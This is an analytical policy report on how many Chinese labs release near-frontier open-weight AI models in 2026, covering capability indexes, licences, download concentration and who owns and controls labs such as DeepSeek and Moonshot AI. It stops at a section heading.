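# How many Chinese labs release frontier open-weight AI models, and how independent they are

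## What open weights are and why the number of publishing labs matters

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that turn an input, such as a user's question, into an output. The developer sets them by training the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the numbers repeatedly until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights, however, are stored as a file that can be quite small. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), lists Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, at one trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is about a terabyte, which fits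 on an ordinary external hard drive.

The leading American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Customers type into a chatbot or send requests from other software through an application programming interface (API), but they never receive the weights. The provider can refuse some requests, fix a flaw for every user at once, close an account or end the service. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it a little further on their own examples.

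A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of those powers. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, described the consequences in a July 2024 report on open models. Users can adapt the model in ways its developer never planned by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with other models, which takes far less money and skill than training one from scratch. They can also run it on their own or rented machines, so a hospital or bank need not send its data to the developer. The developer cannot see what users do with the model or cut off their access.

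Safeguards are weaker for the same reason. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, which other researchers defeated by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. A skilled team can also remove the safeguards once and publish the altered copy, so casual users don't have to do it themselves. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so at the frontier they expect the direct danger to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Everyone else can still use such a model through a company that hosts it. Huawei, for instance, has marketed DeepSeek's models through its cloud service in parts of Africa. These customers again depend on an intermediary, but no single company controls access, so a customer who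 loses one host can look for another.

People often call these models "open source", though the label usually overstates how open they are. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes two senses of the term. Under the strict definition of the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for software licences, the developer must publish the underlying data and the training method as well as the weights. In the looser sense, users only need to be able to download the weights and run them for free. Chinese usage generally follows the looser sense. The People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), for example, says that "open source" in AI primarily refers to open weights. Licences also vary. Meinhardt and colleagues note that DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model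 in December 2024, then released R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which permits nearly everything.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can use and modify the model indefinitely. But without the training data and code, they cannot retrain it from scratch and get little help in building its successor. Users therefore still depend on the labs for new models.

### Why nobody can recall a release

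A lab can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined user can still find a copy that someone else saved or re-uploaded. In 2023 the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral model over BitTorrent instead, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server for an authority to shut down. Webster (2026), in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, expects no practical effect if Beijing orders a company to withdraw weights it has already published, though he thinks companies might take the files off their main pages to comply formally.

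NTIA points out that users tend to run very large models in commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests are more effective than they are against a file on someone's laptop. A government could probably stop large, law-abiding companies on its own territory from offering a given model, but it could not get the copies back and would have little power over a data centre in another country. This is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

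*Availability* at a given date is the measured capability of the best open-weight model published by then. Because old releases stay in circulation, availability can rise or stay level but cannot fall. If a lab stops publishing, people keep the models they already have, but they lose the difference between the later models they would have had and the ones they get instead.

### The substitution argument

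If the United States forbade its companies to publish the weights of their strongest models, or the companies decided against it themselves, the effect on what the world can download would depend on what other labs publish. The world would lose the whole difference between those models and the best weights already out if nobody else published anything comparable, but almost nothing if a lab elsewhere published an equally good model the same month. NTIA made this point in 2024, writing that if other countries able to build such models do not restrict them too, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy". This was one of several reasons the agency recommended no restriction at that time, while keeping the option for later.

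Some contributors to Just Security, an American journal of law and security policy, go further. They argued in 2026 that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would redirect the worldwide spread of open AI toward Chinese models. The existence of a substitute implies that a ban would achieve little, but the claim that a ban would do harm also depends on a judgement about whose models the world should build on.

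A contributor to Tech Policy Press objected to this reasoning in the same year. The contributor argued that mandatory safety reviews are ineffective unless a government can ban the models that fail them, and that "others will download it anyway" resembles the old argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. The comparison is fair in that a law can be worth having even if some people evade it. But somebody has to manufacture every extra gun, whereas one published file can be copied worldwide at almost no cost, so a single source outside the law's reach undermines the policy far more. The objection is strongest where no such source exists yet, because a ban then keeps the capability from becoming freely available for a while, which may greatly help people who have to prepare defences.

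Some people inside the labs reason the same way. Tse and colleagues write that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Several of them work at Z.ai, a Chinese lab that publishes weights, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but NTIA and Bengio and colleagues use much the same test, which they call marginal risk. However, the test can excuse every lab at once. If two labs are about to publish equally capable models, each can truthfully claim that its own release changes nothing, given the other's, even though the two releases together change a lot. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can compound over successive releases. NTIA also declined to infer that an unsafe model is fine to publish because equally unsafe ones exist. The substitution argument is therefore best read as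 a prediction about what a restriction would achieve, and its accuracy depends on who else publishes, how close their models come and how soon they follow.

### An example with three labs

In a hypothetical example, the best weights anyone can download today score 50 on a capability index. Labs A, B and C have each finished a new model, scoring 60, 58 and 55 respectively.

| Labs that publish | Availability | Average score of the new releases |
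|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60 | 57.7 |
| A and B | 60 | 59 |
| B and C | 58 | 56.5 |
| A only | 60 | 60 |
| C only | 55 | 55 |
| None | 50 | – |

If C holds back, the average of the new releases rises but availability does not change. Availability also stays the same if both B and C hold back, as long as A publishes. If the two strongest labs hold back, the weakest lab's release still provides half of the ten-point advance. Availability stays at 50 only if all three hold back. Because availability depends on the best release, neither the average nor the share of labs that hold back is a useful measure of it.

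If A is in the United States and B and C are in China, an American ban lowers availability from 60 to 58. Whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on what a model scoring 60 can do that a model scoring 58 cannot, and a single index will not always show this. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the leading Chinese model families had different strengths: Moonshot's in coding and software tool use, Alibaba's in languages and images, and DeepSeek's in step-by-step reasoning. The next-best model overall may therefore be a poor replacement for a particular task, whether harmful or useful.

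The example also leaves out timing. If B had finished its model six months after A, the ban would have kept availability at 50 or 55 for those six months, until B's release raised it to 58.

### Three questions that people run together

"How many Chinese labs are there?" can mean at least three things, and they have different answers.

The number of labs that can publish weights close enough to the best closed models to substitute for them depends on chips, staff, money and know-how. Not every lab that can publish chooses to, and a lab's choice can change. Baidu's chief executive had been among the loudest defenders of closed models in China, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. In the spring of 2026, Alibaba kept its most capable model closed for the first time. Both companies were able to publish before and after these decisions, but their willingness to do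 so changed.

The remaining question is how many labs a single government decision could stop from publishing open weights. Outsiders find it hard to tell such a decision from a commercial one. After Alibaba changed course, Webster writes, some observers wondered whether the government was behind it and whether other labs would follow. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai then all published new models, which suggested to him that Alibaba had acted on company strategy. His reading is sensible, since a government order would probably have affected several labs at once. But the releases don't show what would happen if an order came, and by mid-2026 Reuters was reporting that China's Ministry of Commerce had discussed limits with several of the companies.

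This last question can matter more than the other two. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that each lab independently has a 30% chance of ceasing to publish for its own reasons. The chance that all of them stop is 0.3³, or 2.7%, with three labs and about one in two million with twelve. If there is also a 20% chance of a government order that stops every lab, the chance that all of them stop rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 22%, with three labs and to about 20% with twelve. The nine additional labs then make almost no difference to that risk, but if no order comes, they make it more likely that a strong lab keeps publishing.

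### From one Chinese firm to a dozen

In a December 2025 brief, Meinhardt and colleagues wrote that "more than a dozen Chinese organizations" had developed and openly released powerful models. They named large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, startups such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax, and research institutes such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. When the Hangzhou startup DeepSeek released R1 in January of that year, much of the discussion abroad had treated Chinese open-weight AI as the work of that one firm. Webster, who co-wrote the brief, wrote in mid-2026 that Chinese labs supplied practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models.

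The figure of a dozen labs roughly measures choice alone. Meinhardt and colleagues set no score that a model must reach to count as powerful, and they say that a comprehensive map of the field was beyond the scope of their brief. Their list also includes a lab if its best weights trail the leader's by a year, although in the three-lab example such a lab would add nothing to availability as long as a stronger one kept publishing. They do not estimate whether one decision could stop all the labs from publishing. They saw no imminent sign of a change in policy, but warned that a serious AI incident or a threat to national security could lead the Chinese government to constrain open-weight development quickly.

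## Counting the labs: which tests to use and what they give

Meinhardt and colleagues had a dozen labs in mind, but a count of only those whose weights could replace a closed American model depends on which index is used, how far a lab may trail the best closed and the best open model, how old its release may be, whether the weights must already be downloadable, and which licence terms count as open. For late November 2026, the count is one, six or about nine labs, and most of that spread comes from the capability tests.

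### Which index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the same tests on models from most large labs and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. Labs choose the tests and settings for their own figures, so an outside index is the better starting point. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, the Japanese edition of its comparison of open-weight models, used version 5.0.1 of the index on 22 November 2026. That version combines nine tests, including tests of office work with documents, software engineering, scientific work through a command line, physics problems and the recall of facts without guessing.

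Scores from different versions of Artificial Analysis' test suite can't be compared. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on version 4.3.2 in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and 46 on version 5.0.1 a month later. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced some tests, such as one on reasoning over long texts, with harder ones, not because the model had got worse. Someone who compared October's 55 with another lab's November score would overstate Moonshot's lead by nine points.

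### How close to the best closed model

Version 4.3.2 gives the clearest comparison with closed models. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the software developer Willison (2026) compared K3.1 Pro's score of 55 with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He wrote that no earlier open-weight model, whether released or only promised, had scored so well against the frontier.

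The gap is probably larger on version 5.0.1. Moonshot has published percentage scores for five of the nine tests, and the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reprinted them. On those five, Opus 5.5 averages about 58 and K3.1 Pro about 50. The whole difference comes from HLE-Diamond, a hard exam (61 against 39), and Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work (63 against 38). Neither was part of version 4.3.2. On the other three tests, K3.1 Pro is level or slightly ahead.

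A workable strict test is whether a lab's open weights score within ten points of the best closed model on the same version. Moonshot passes easily on version 4.3.2 and, if those five tests are a fair guide, narrowly on 5.0.1. The next lab, Tencent, scores 35 on 5.0.1, so it would pass only if no closed model scored above 45. That would put K3.1 Pro ahead of every closed model, which Moonshot's own results make very unlikely. The ten-point limit is a judgement, and a limit of five would probably leave no Chinese lab on the newer version.

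### How close to the best open model

If the best open-weight model became unavailable, the loss would depend on how far the other labs trail it. On version 5.0.1, the best model scores 46, 11 points ahead of the next lab. Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Ant Group score between 35 and 30, and Alibaba's open model scores 20.

A cut-off inside the group of labs scoring between 30 and 35 would be a poor choice, because one point of measurement error could change the count. At 70% of the leader's score, or 32.2, three labs pass and Z.ai misses by a fraction of a point. At 65%, or 29.9, six pass. Half the leader's score is 23, which falls in the gap between Alibaba and everyone else, and any cut-off from 21 to 30 gives the same six labs. Half the score doesn't mean half the capability, because index points aren't equal units of capability. The only advantage of this threshold is that small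 errors don't change the count.

### How recent the release

A model's age doesn't affect its availability, but a lab that last released one long ago may no longer be a source of new models. Twelve months since the last release seems a fair limit for counting a lab as active. This limit excludes Baidu, unless the company has released something stronger since Ernie 4.5 in June 2025.

The date of the count matters more. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), on 30 April Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro both scored 54 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 52, while the best closed model, GPT-5.5, scored 60. All three labs would have passed the ten-point test that only Moonshot passes now. The April scores come from an older version of the index, on which ten points may have meant something different, but within about half a year a near-tie between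 three labs became a clear lead for Moonshot.

### Whether the weights are out yet

Labs often announce a model as open before anyone can download it. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro to API customers on 23 October and, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, planned to release the full weights by 4 November. In the meantime, Artificial Analysis correctly labelled the model proprietary. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 4 November, as the newspaper Metro Libre reported.

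Tencent presented Hy4 as an open model on the same day, but Exame's *Tencent lança Hy4* (2026) reported that the weights and the technical safety documents were still to come "in the next days". Anyone counting that evening should have used the August preview, whose weights were already on Hugging Face and three other platforms, according to Tencent's *Hy4 preview* model card. By 22 November, Artificial Analysis had listed Hy4 in its open-weight comparison, which covers only models with downloadable weights.

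Most people who can download K3.1 Pro cannot run it. IT之家 puts its 2.8 trillion parameters at about 5.6 terabytes in the usual 16-bit format and 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash needs about 276 gigabytes at four bits, which still requires a server, but many more organisations have one that size.

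### Which licences count as open

Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3.1 Pro. Metro Libre reports that the licence lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, with two conditions. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3.1-Pro" in its interface.

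The licence for the previous model, K3, has the same thresholds, and its full text is on the model page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*. The $20 million threshold in that licence counts all revenue of a company and its affiliates over any twelve months, not just revenue from Kimi. It applies to companies that run a "Model as a Service" business, meaning that they give outsiders access to a language model with meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data. A company over the threshold must reach an agreement before any commercial use of K3. Purely internal use is exempt, and so is use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

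Under those terms, a hospital group with revenue of $500 million can run K3 for its own staff without asking anyone. A bank can build it into specific features of a customer app without an agreement, though it must show the name if the app is large enough. A cloud company with revenue of $25 million needs Moonshot's consent even if hosting K3 would bring in only a small part of that. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot therefore regains some say over who may host K3, and most customers would use a model this large through a host. It does not seem to have used that power to keep K3 scarce. When the weights came out in July, Willison counted seven providers that offered K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models and hosts.

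Moonshot's terms have grown stricter. When it released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it added only the display condition to the MIT licence. Maffulli (2025) raised a question about even that condition on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, in *A new kind of badgeware license?* (badgeware is software whose users must show the maker's badge). Moonshot added the condition for hosting companies later. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source".

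Some labs use looser licences than Moonshot, and others use stricter ones. DeepSeek published V4 Pro and V4 Flash under the plain MIT licence, according to Alibaba Cloud's *开源模型协议条款说明*, a list of licences for the open models that Alibaba hosts. BestHub, a site for developers, reports that the licence for MiniMax's M2.7 bans commercial use without written permission. Artificial Analysis labels a model "Commercial Use Restricted" if its licence puts conditions on business use and "Non-commercial" if its licence forbids it. By those definitions, K3.1 Pro is "Commercial Use Restricted".

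Whether such conditions should disqualify a lab depends on the purpose of the count. Someone who wants to misuse a model will ignore the licence, so an estimate of which models are available for misuse should include every downloadable one. A company that wants to build a business on the weights should leave out M2.7 and read Moonshot's terms closely. Moonshot is the only lab that passes the strict capability test, and its licence is not a standard one such as MIT, so also requiring a standard licence would leave no labs in the count.

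### The labs in November 2026

The table gives each lab's strongest listed open-weight model. Most are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters (the "active" ones) to process each token, a word or piece of a word.

| Lab | Model | Release | Total / active parameters | Licence | Score, version 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 Nov 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | Own, with conditions for large companies | 46 |
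| Tencent | Hy4 | Nov 2026 | 774B / 50.2B | – | 35 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash 1017 | Oct 2026 | 552B / 16B | MIT for V4 | 33 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM-5.3 | by Aug 2026 | 753B / 40B | – | 32 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Sep 2026 | 1T / 42B | – | 30 |
| Ant Group | Ling 3.1 Flash 1019 | Oct 2026 | 560B / 25B | – | 30 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 27B | by Nov 2026 | 27B / 27B | – | 20 |
| MiniMax | M3 | by Aug 2026 | 428B / – | Non-commercial for M2.7 | – |
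| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 | by July 2026 | 1.6T / – | – | – |
| StepFun | – | – | – | – | – |
| Baidu | Ernie 4.5 | June 2025 | – | – | – |

A dash marks an unconfirmed value. The October dates for DeepSeek and Ant come from the date codes in the models' names (1017 and 1019). Scores and parameter counts for the first seven labs are from Artificial Analysis.

The four labs without a score are not necessarily weak. LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, was one of the two largest Chinese models before K3 appeared, and MiniMax was developing a model of 2.7 trillion parameters in July, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. But size is a poor guide to capability. Xiaomi's model is almost twice as large as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and scores three points lower. Artificial Analysis names K3.1 Pro, Hy4, V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 as the four best open-weight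 models, in that order, so none of the unscored models that it has tested can be above 32. In the summer, Willison noted that Artificial Analysis ranked M3 behind an earlier DeepSeek model, V4 Flash 0731.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is missing because its best models are closed. It is a strong developer and has published weights for lesser models, so a count of labs that could publish frontier-class weights would include it. Alibaba scores 20 for the same reason. Its most capable model, Qwen4-Max, is closed, so the score reflects only the models Alibaba releases openly, not the best it can build.

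Three thresholds then give these counts:

| Threshold | Labs that pass | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: within ten points of the best closed model | Moonshot | 1 |
| Middle: at least half the best open model's score | Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, Ant | 6 |
| Loose: any general model with downloadable weights from the past twelve months | The same six, Alibaba, MiniMax, Meituan | 9 |

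The loose count includes Alibaba, MiniMax and Meituan. The middle count excludes Alibaba because of its score, and the other two because they have no score. The strict count includes only Moonshot. The loose count would rise to ten if StepFun, a Shanghai startup, has published a general model in the past year, and to eleven if Baidu also has a newer release than Ernie 4.5. The middle count could rise to nine at most, if MiniMax, Meituan and StepFun all turned out to score between 23 and 32.

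Only the strict threshold matches the term "frontier-class". It counts the labs that could replace a withheld American model today. The middle threshold identifies the labs that would determine what is available without Moonshot, though at a visibly lower level. The loose threshold mostly counts organisations that regularly publish models, and that number is likely to keep growing. Osawa, in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, describes three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry that have started building their own language models.

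### A second measure, and how scores mislead

Arena, a platform that ranks models by how well they work for users, offers a check on the order. Its Agent Arena ranking uses signals from real sessions in which a model carries out a long task, rather than users' choices between two answers. The signals include whether the user confirms that the task is done, praises the model, complains or has to correct it, and whether the model's commands fail. Arena uses them to estimate how much better or worse than average each model performs. IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro scored 5.1% above average over more than 17,500 sessions, compared with 0.9% above average for K3.

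That made K3.1 Pro the best open-weight model, as it was on Artificial Analysis. But it ranked only thirteenth among all models on Agent Arena, compared with fourth of 215 on Artificial Analysis in October. The two lists may include different closed models and settings, so the ranks aren't directly comparable. Still, thirteenth place is a reason to doubt that K3.1 Pro has quite caught up with the closed frontier. Three other open-weight models did better on the most direct measure, users confirming that the task succeeded. Arena provides less evidence about the labs below Moonshot. The August preview of Hy4 ranked 23rd on Arena's separate web development list, according to The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3*.

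Labs' own scores need more caution. The News International reports that in Tencent's tests, Hy4 beat GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on every task and had mixed results against K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis put Hy4 only two or three points ahead of GLM-5.3 and V4.1 Flash, and eleven points behind K3.1 Pro. A reader who relied on Tencent's tests alone would have counted two labs at the top instead of one.

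Moonshot's figures hold up somewhat better. On the five shared tests, its numbers average 50 for its own K3.1 Pro, 33 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 30 for GLM-5.3. Artificial Analysis, using all nine tests, gives 46, 33 and 32. Moonshot seems to have treated its rivals fairly and may have favored its own model by a few points, although the four tests missing from its average could also explain the difference.

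Using an outside index does not prevent benchmark-specific training, in which a lab trains its model on tasks that resemble the tests, so that its scores improve more than its general ability. Moonshot reports K3.1 Pro's results on at least six of the nine tests in version 5.0.1, so it knows what Artificial Analysis measures. It made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, across what it calls "hundreds of downstream domains". The resulting model is uneven. It beats all three closed models in Moonshot's table on AutomationBench-AA, a test of work in business software, but trails all three by at least 15 points on HLE-Diamond. The scores alone don't show whether Moonshot trained towards tests like AutomationBench-AA or simply wanted a model that is good at office work. The rise on Agent Arena, where users supply the tasks,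 suggests that at least part of the improvement is real.

Even in Moonshot's own table, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores higher than K3.1 Pro on DeepSWE, a software engineering test (77.0 against 75.5), and on an internal cybersecurity test (85.7 against 81.0). Moonshot had removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. The Chinese weights most capable of hacking may therefore not come from the lab at the top of the index.

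### Counting by use

The labs whose models people build on are a different group. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads and derivatives of about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting a published one. Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's Llama, the most popular base in 2024, had fallen from a peak of 44% to 11% by then.

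Shares like these can be turned into an *effective number* of suppliers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If four suppliers have 25% each, N is 1 / (4 × 0.0625) = 4. If one of them has nearly 100%, N is just above 1, because the other three add almost nothing to the sum.

Qwen's 69% share contributes 0.476 to the sum of squared shares, so N cannot exceed 1 / 0.476, or about 2.1, however many other suppliers there are. Including Llama's 11% lowers the maximum to 2.05, and if a single supplier held the remaining 20%, N would be 1.9. The world's developers were therefore drawing on the equivalent of about two equal suppliers. Concentration was even higher among Chinese labs alone. Lambert and Brand put China's share of new derivatives that month at 70%, which leaves about one percentage point for all Chinese labs other than Alibaba and an effective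 number barely above one.

Downloads show much the same pattern. Qwen had 942 million by March 2026, about four-fifths of the Chinese total of 1.15 billion. In February alone it had 153.6 million, against 71.2 million for the next eight large developers combined. But downloads measure use only loosely. Automated testing systems download small models repeatedly, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves it to a million people counts as one download. Chinese users' downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's platform, aren't counted. Lambert and Brand also campaign for more American investment in open models, so they have some interest in showing a large Chinese lead, but they publish their list of tracked models, and their other indicators are consistent with the download figures.

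Which lab leads in downloads depends on model size. DeepSeek had 47% of downloads among models above 250 billion parameters, a class that includes every lab in the middle count. That share caps the effective number at about 4.5. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek received 31.1% of the traffic to leading open models in January 2026 and Xiaomi 27.2%, which caps the effective number there at 5.9. Use of large models is spread over several labs, much as capability is.

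The concentration thus comes from small models. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models below 10 billion parameters, because these run on cheap hardware and are easy to build into other software. Alibaba publishes many of them. The Qwen3 family has 66 models, and six of its smallest had as many downloads in February 2026 as everything from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Moonshot, by contrast, is known for one or two very large models at a time. A lab can lead the capability index with one model that few people can run, but it needs models in every convenient size to become the default base for other people's work.

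Small differences in quality also lead to large differences in use. People usually choose the best model that fits their hardware, even if the next is only slightly worse, and then have reasons to keep it. A team that has fine-tuned a Qwen model, for example, has data, tests and software that fit it. Llama still had 11% of new derivatives in 2026, although Meta had released little in the previous year. People who rent a model through a service like OpenRouter have far less to redo when they switch. After Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, its share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter rose from zero to 27.2% by January.

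## Who owns and funds the labs

If two labs have the same controlling owner, that owner can decide whether both publish their models. Among the nine labs in the loose count, no two clearly have the same controller, although Alibaba owns about a third of Ant Group. But Alibaba and Tencent have invested in most of the startups. If each could stop every lab it has invested in from publishing, Xiaomi would be the only one of the six labs in the middle count that neither could stop. Moonshot's releases in 2026 suggest that Alibaba, at least, doesn't have that power or doesn't use it.

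### What a shareholder can stop

A lab's chief executive decides whether to publish a model, and the board can overrule or replace the chief executive. Shareholders do not normally vote on the decision, so an investor's influence depends more on its rights than on how much it invested.

An investor with a minority stake can't win a vote alone, but can complain, sell or refuse to invest again. Under Chinese company law, changing a company's articles of association takes two-thirds of the votes, so an investor with more than a third can block a change, but releasing a model doesn't require one. A board seat gives an investor early notice of the lab's plans and one vote among several.

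Investors usually get a veto through a contract. Startups often promise, for example, not to sell the company or issue new shares without their investors' consent. If the contract also requires consent for licensing core technology, that requirement could cover the release of a flagship model's weights. These contracts are mostly private, so outsiders can't rule out such a veto. The Hong Kong stock exchange generally requires these special rights to end when a company lists, which makes a hidden veto less likely at Z.ai and MiniMax, which both listed there in 2026.

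Control means the power to appoint most of a company's board or to manage a partnership. Only a controller could reliably stop a model release. A veto holder could stop one if the contract covers releases, and a single director would have to persuade the other directors.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the lab through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, until 2026. In June of that year, DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself, about 10 billion from Tencent and about 5 billion from the battery maker CATL. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* relayed a report by the technology news site The Information that investors had to put their money into a partnership Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. Reuters could not verify this, but company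 records from the second round in November show a similar structure.

In that round, 31 investors joined a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. A company 99% owned by Liang manages the partnership, despite holding almost none of its capital. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the company's share of the partnership fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the investors joined. The same company manages the partnership from the first round, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026).

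Tencent and CATL are the joint largest investors in Hangzhou Chengyan, with 9.5653% each. Hangzhou Chengyan owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, so each investor indirectly holds about 1.7% of DeepSeek. Adding their first-round investments, at the valuation reported then, brings Tencent's total stake to roughly 4% and CATL's to roughly 3%.

Liang's own share is far larger. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, a newsletter article, says that in April he held 34% directly and the other 66% through another partnership he controls. DeepSeek's registered capital has since risen from 15 million yuan to 19.92 million. If he has kept those holdings, he now has about 75% (15 / 19.92), enough to pass any shareholder resolution without the votes of the investors' partnerships, which he also controls.

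The one reported exception is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that bought shares in DeepSeek directly and can vote them. It paid about 980 million yuan at a valuation of around 330 billion yuan for a 0.3% stake, which fell to about 0.25% after the second round and is too small to outvote anyone. A small state holding can still carry special rights. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and received a board seat. CIW writes that the national fund also got a seat, apparently on DeepSeek's board, and that no other outside investor did. A single director could argue against a release but could not stop it alone.

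Other state-linked investors supplied 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, compared with 2% of the first, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*, also relaying The Information. These investors include China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the brokerage CITIC Securities. Their second-round money bought just under 5% of DeepSeek, without voting rights.

DeepSeek also seems to have had more bargaining power than its investors. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) cites people close to the deal who say investors asked for better terms and were told there was nothing to discuss. DeepSeek turned down at least one prospective investor that several funds wanted to bring in. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through the partnership. A lab that needed its investors' approval for a release would be unlikely to treat them this way. But a single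 person can end DeepSeek's open releases, so anyone who wants to stop them has to persuade or compel only him.

This may change if DeepSeek goes public. According to 刘, the company has reportedly hired CITIC Securities, one of its new investors, to prepare a 2027 listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. Public shareholders would probably press harder for profit than investors who accepted a five-year lock-up.

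### Moonshot AI

Control of Moonshot matters most because it is the only lab in the strict count, but there is less public evidence about who controls it. The company filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in September, so its prospectus won't be public until later in the process. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say* names Alibaba, Tencent, IDG Capital and HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China) among its investors. Meituan, China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE became investors in May.

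Alibaba's annual report for the year to March 2024 put its stake in Moonshot at about 36%, enough to block changes to Moonshot's articles of association, which require a two-thirds vote. Moonshot has since raised about $2 billion at a valuation of just over $20 billion in the spring and $3.5 billion at $35 billion in the summer, selling about a tenth of the company each time. Those two rounds alone would have cut Alibaba's stake to about 29%, unless it bought more shares.

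Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 and runs it. In July, when Moonshot became a joint-stock company, he became chairman as well as manager, according to 聯合新聞網's *月之暗面完成股份制改造 為上市鋪路*. Reports of the change name two other directors, co-founder Zhou Xinyu and president Zhang Yutong. But the reports cover only what changed, so Alibaba or Tencent could have a board seat that isn't mentioned.

Yang's share of Moonshot is probably much smaller than Liang's share of DeepSeek, and a legal dispute roughly indicates how much Moonshot's early shareholders have been diluted. Yang's previous company, Recurrent AI, received 9.5% of Moonshot's initial shares. Recurrent AI and some of its investors accuse him of moving technology and business to Moonshot without permission, and they want the equivalent of another 10.5% of the initial shares. Yang denies the accusation. Zaobao's *月之暗面创始人杨植麟被指未经授权转移旧公司技术谋取利益*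 (2026), citing Reuters, values the claim at more than $700 million, at a company valuation of $30 billion. That is about 2.3% of Moonshot, so if the estimate allows for dilution, the initial shares now make up a little over a fifth of the company. Yang may have received more shares later, or shares with extra votes. Even so, he may need his investors' consent to run Moonshot, whereas Liang can run DeepSeek without the consent of his.

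### The listed startups and the large companies

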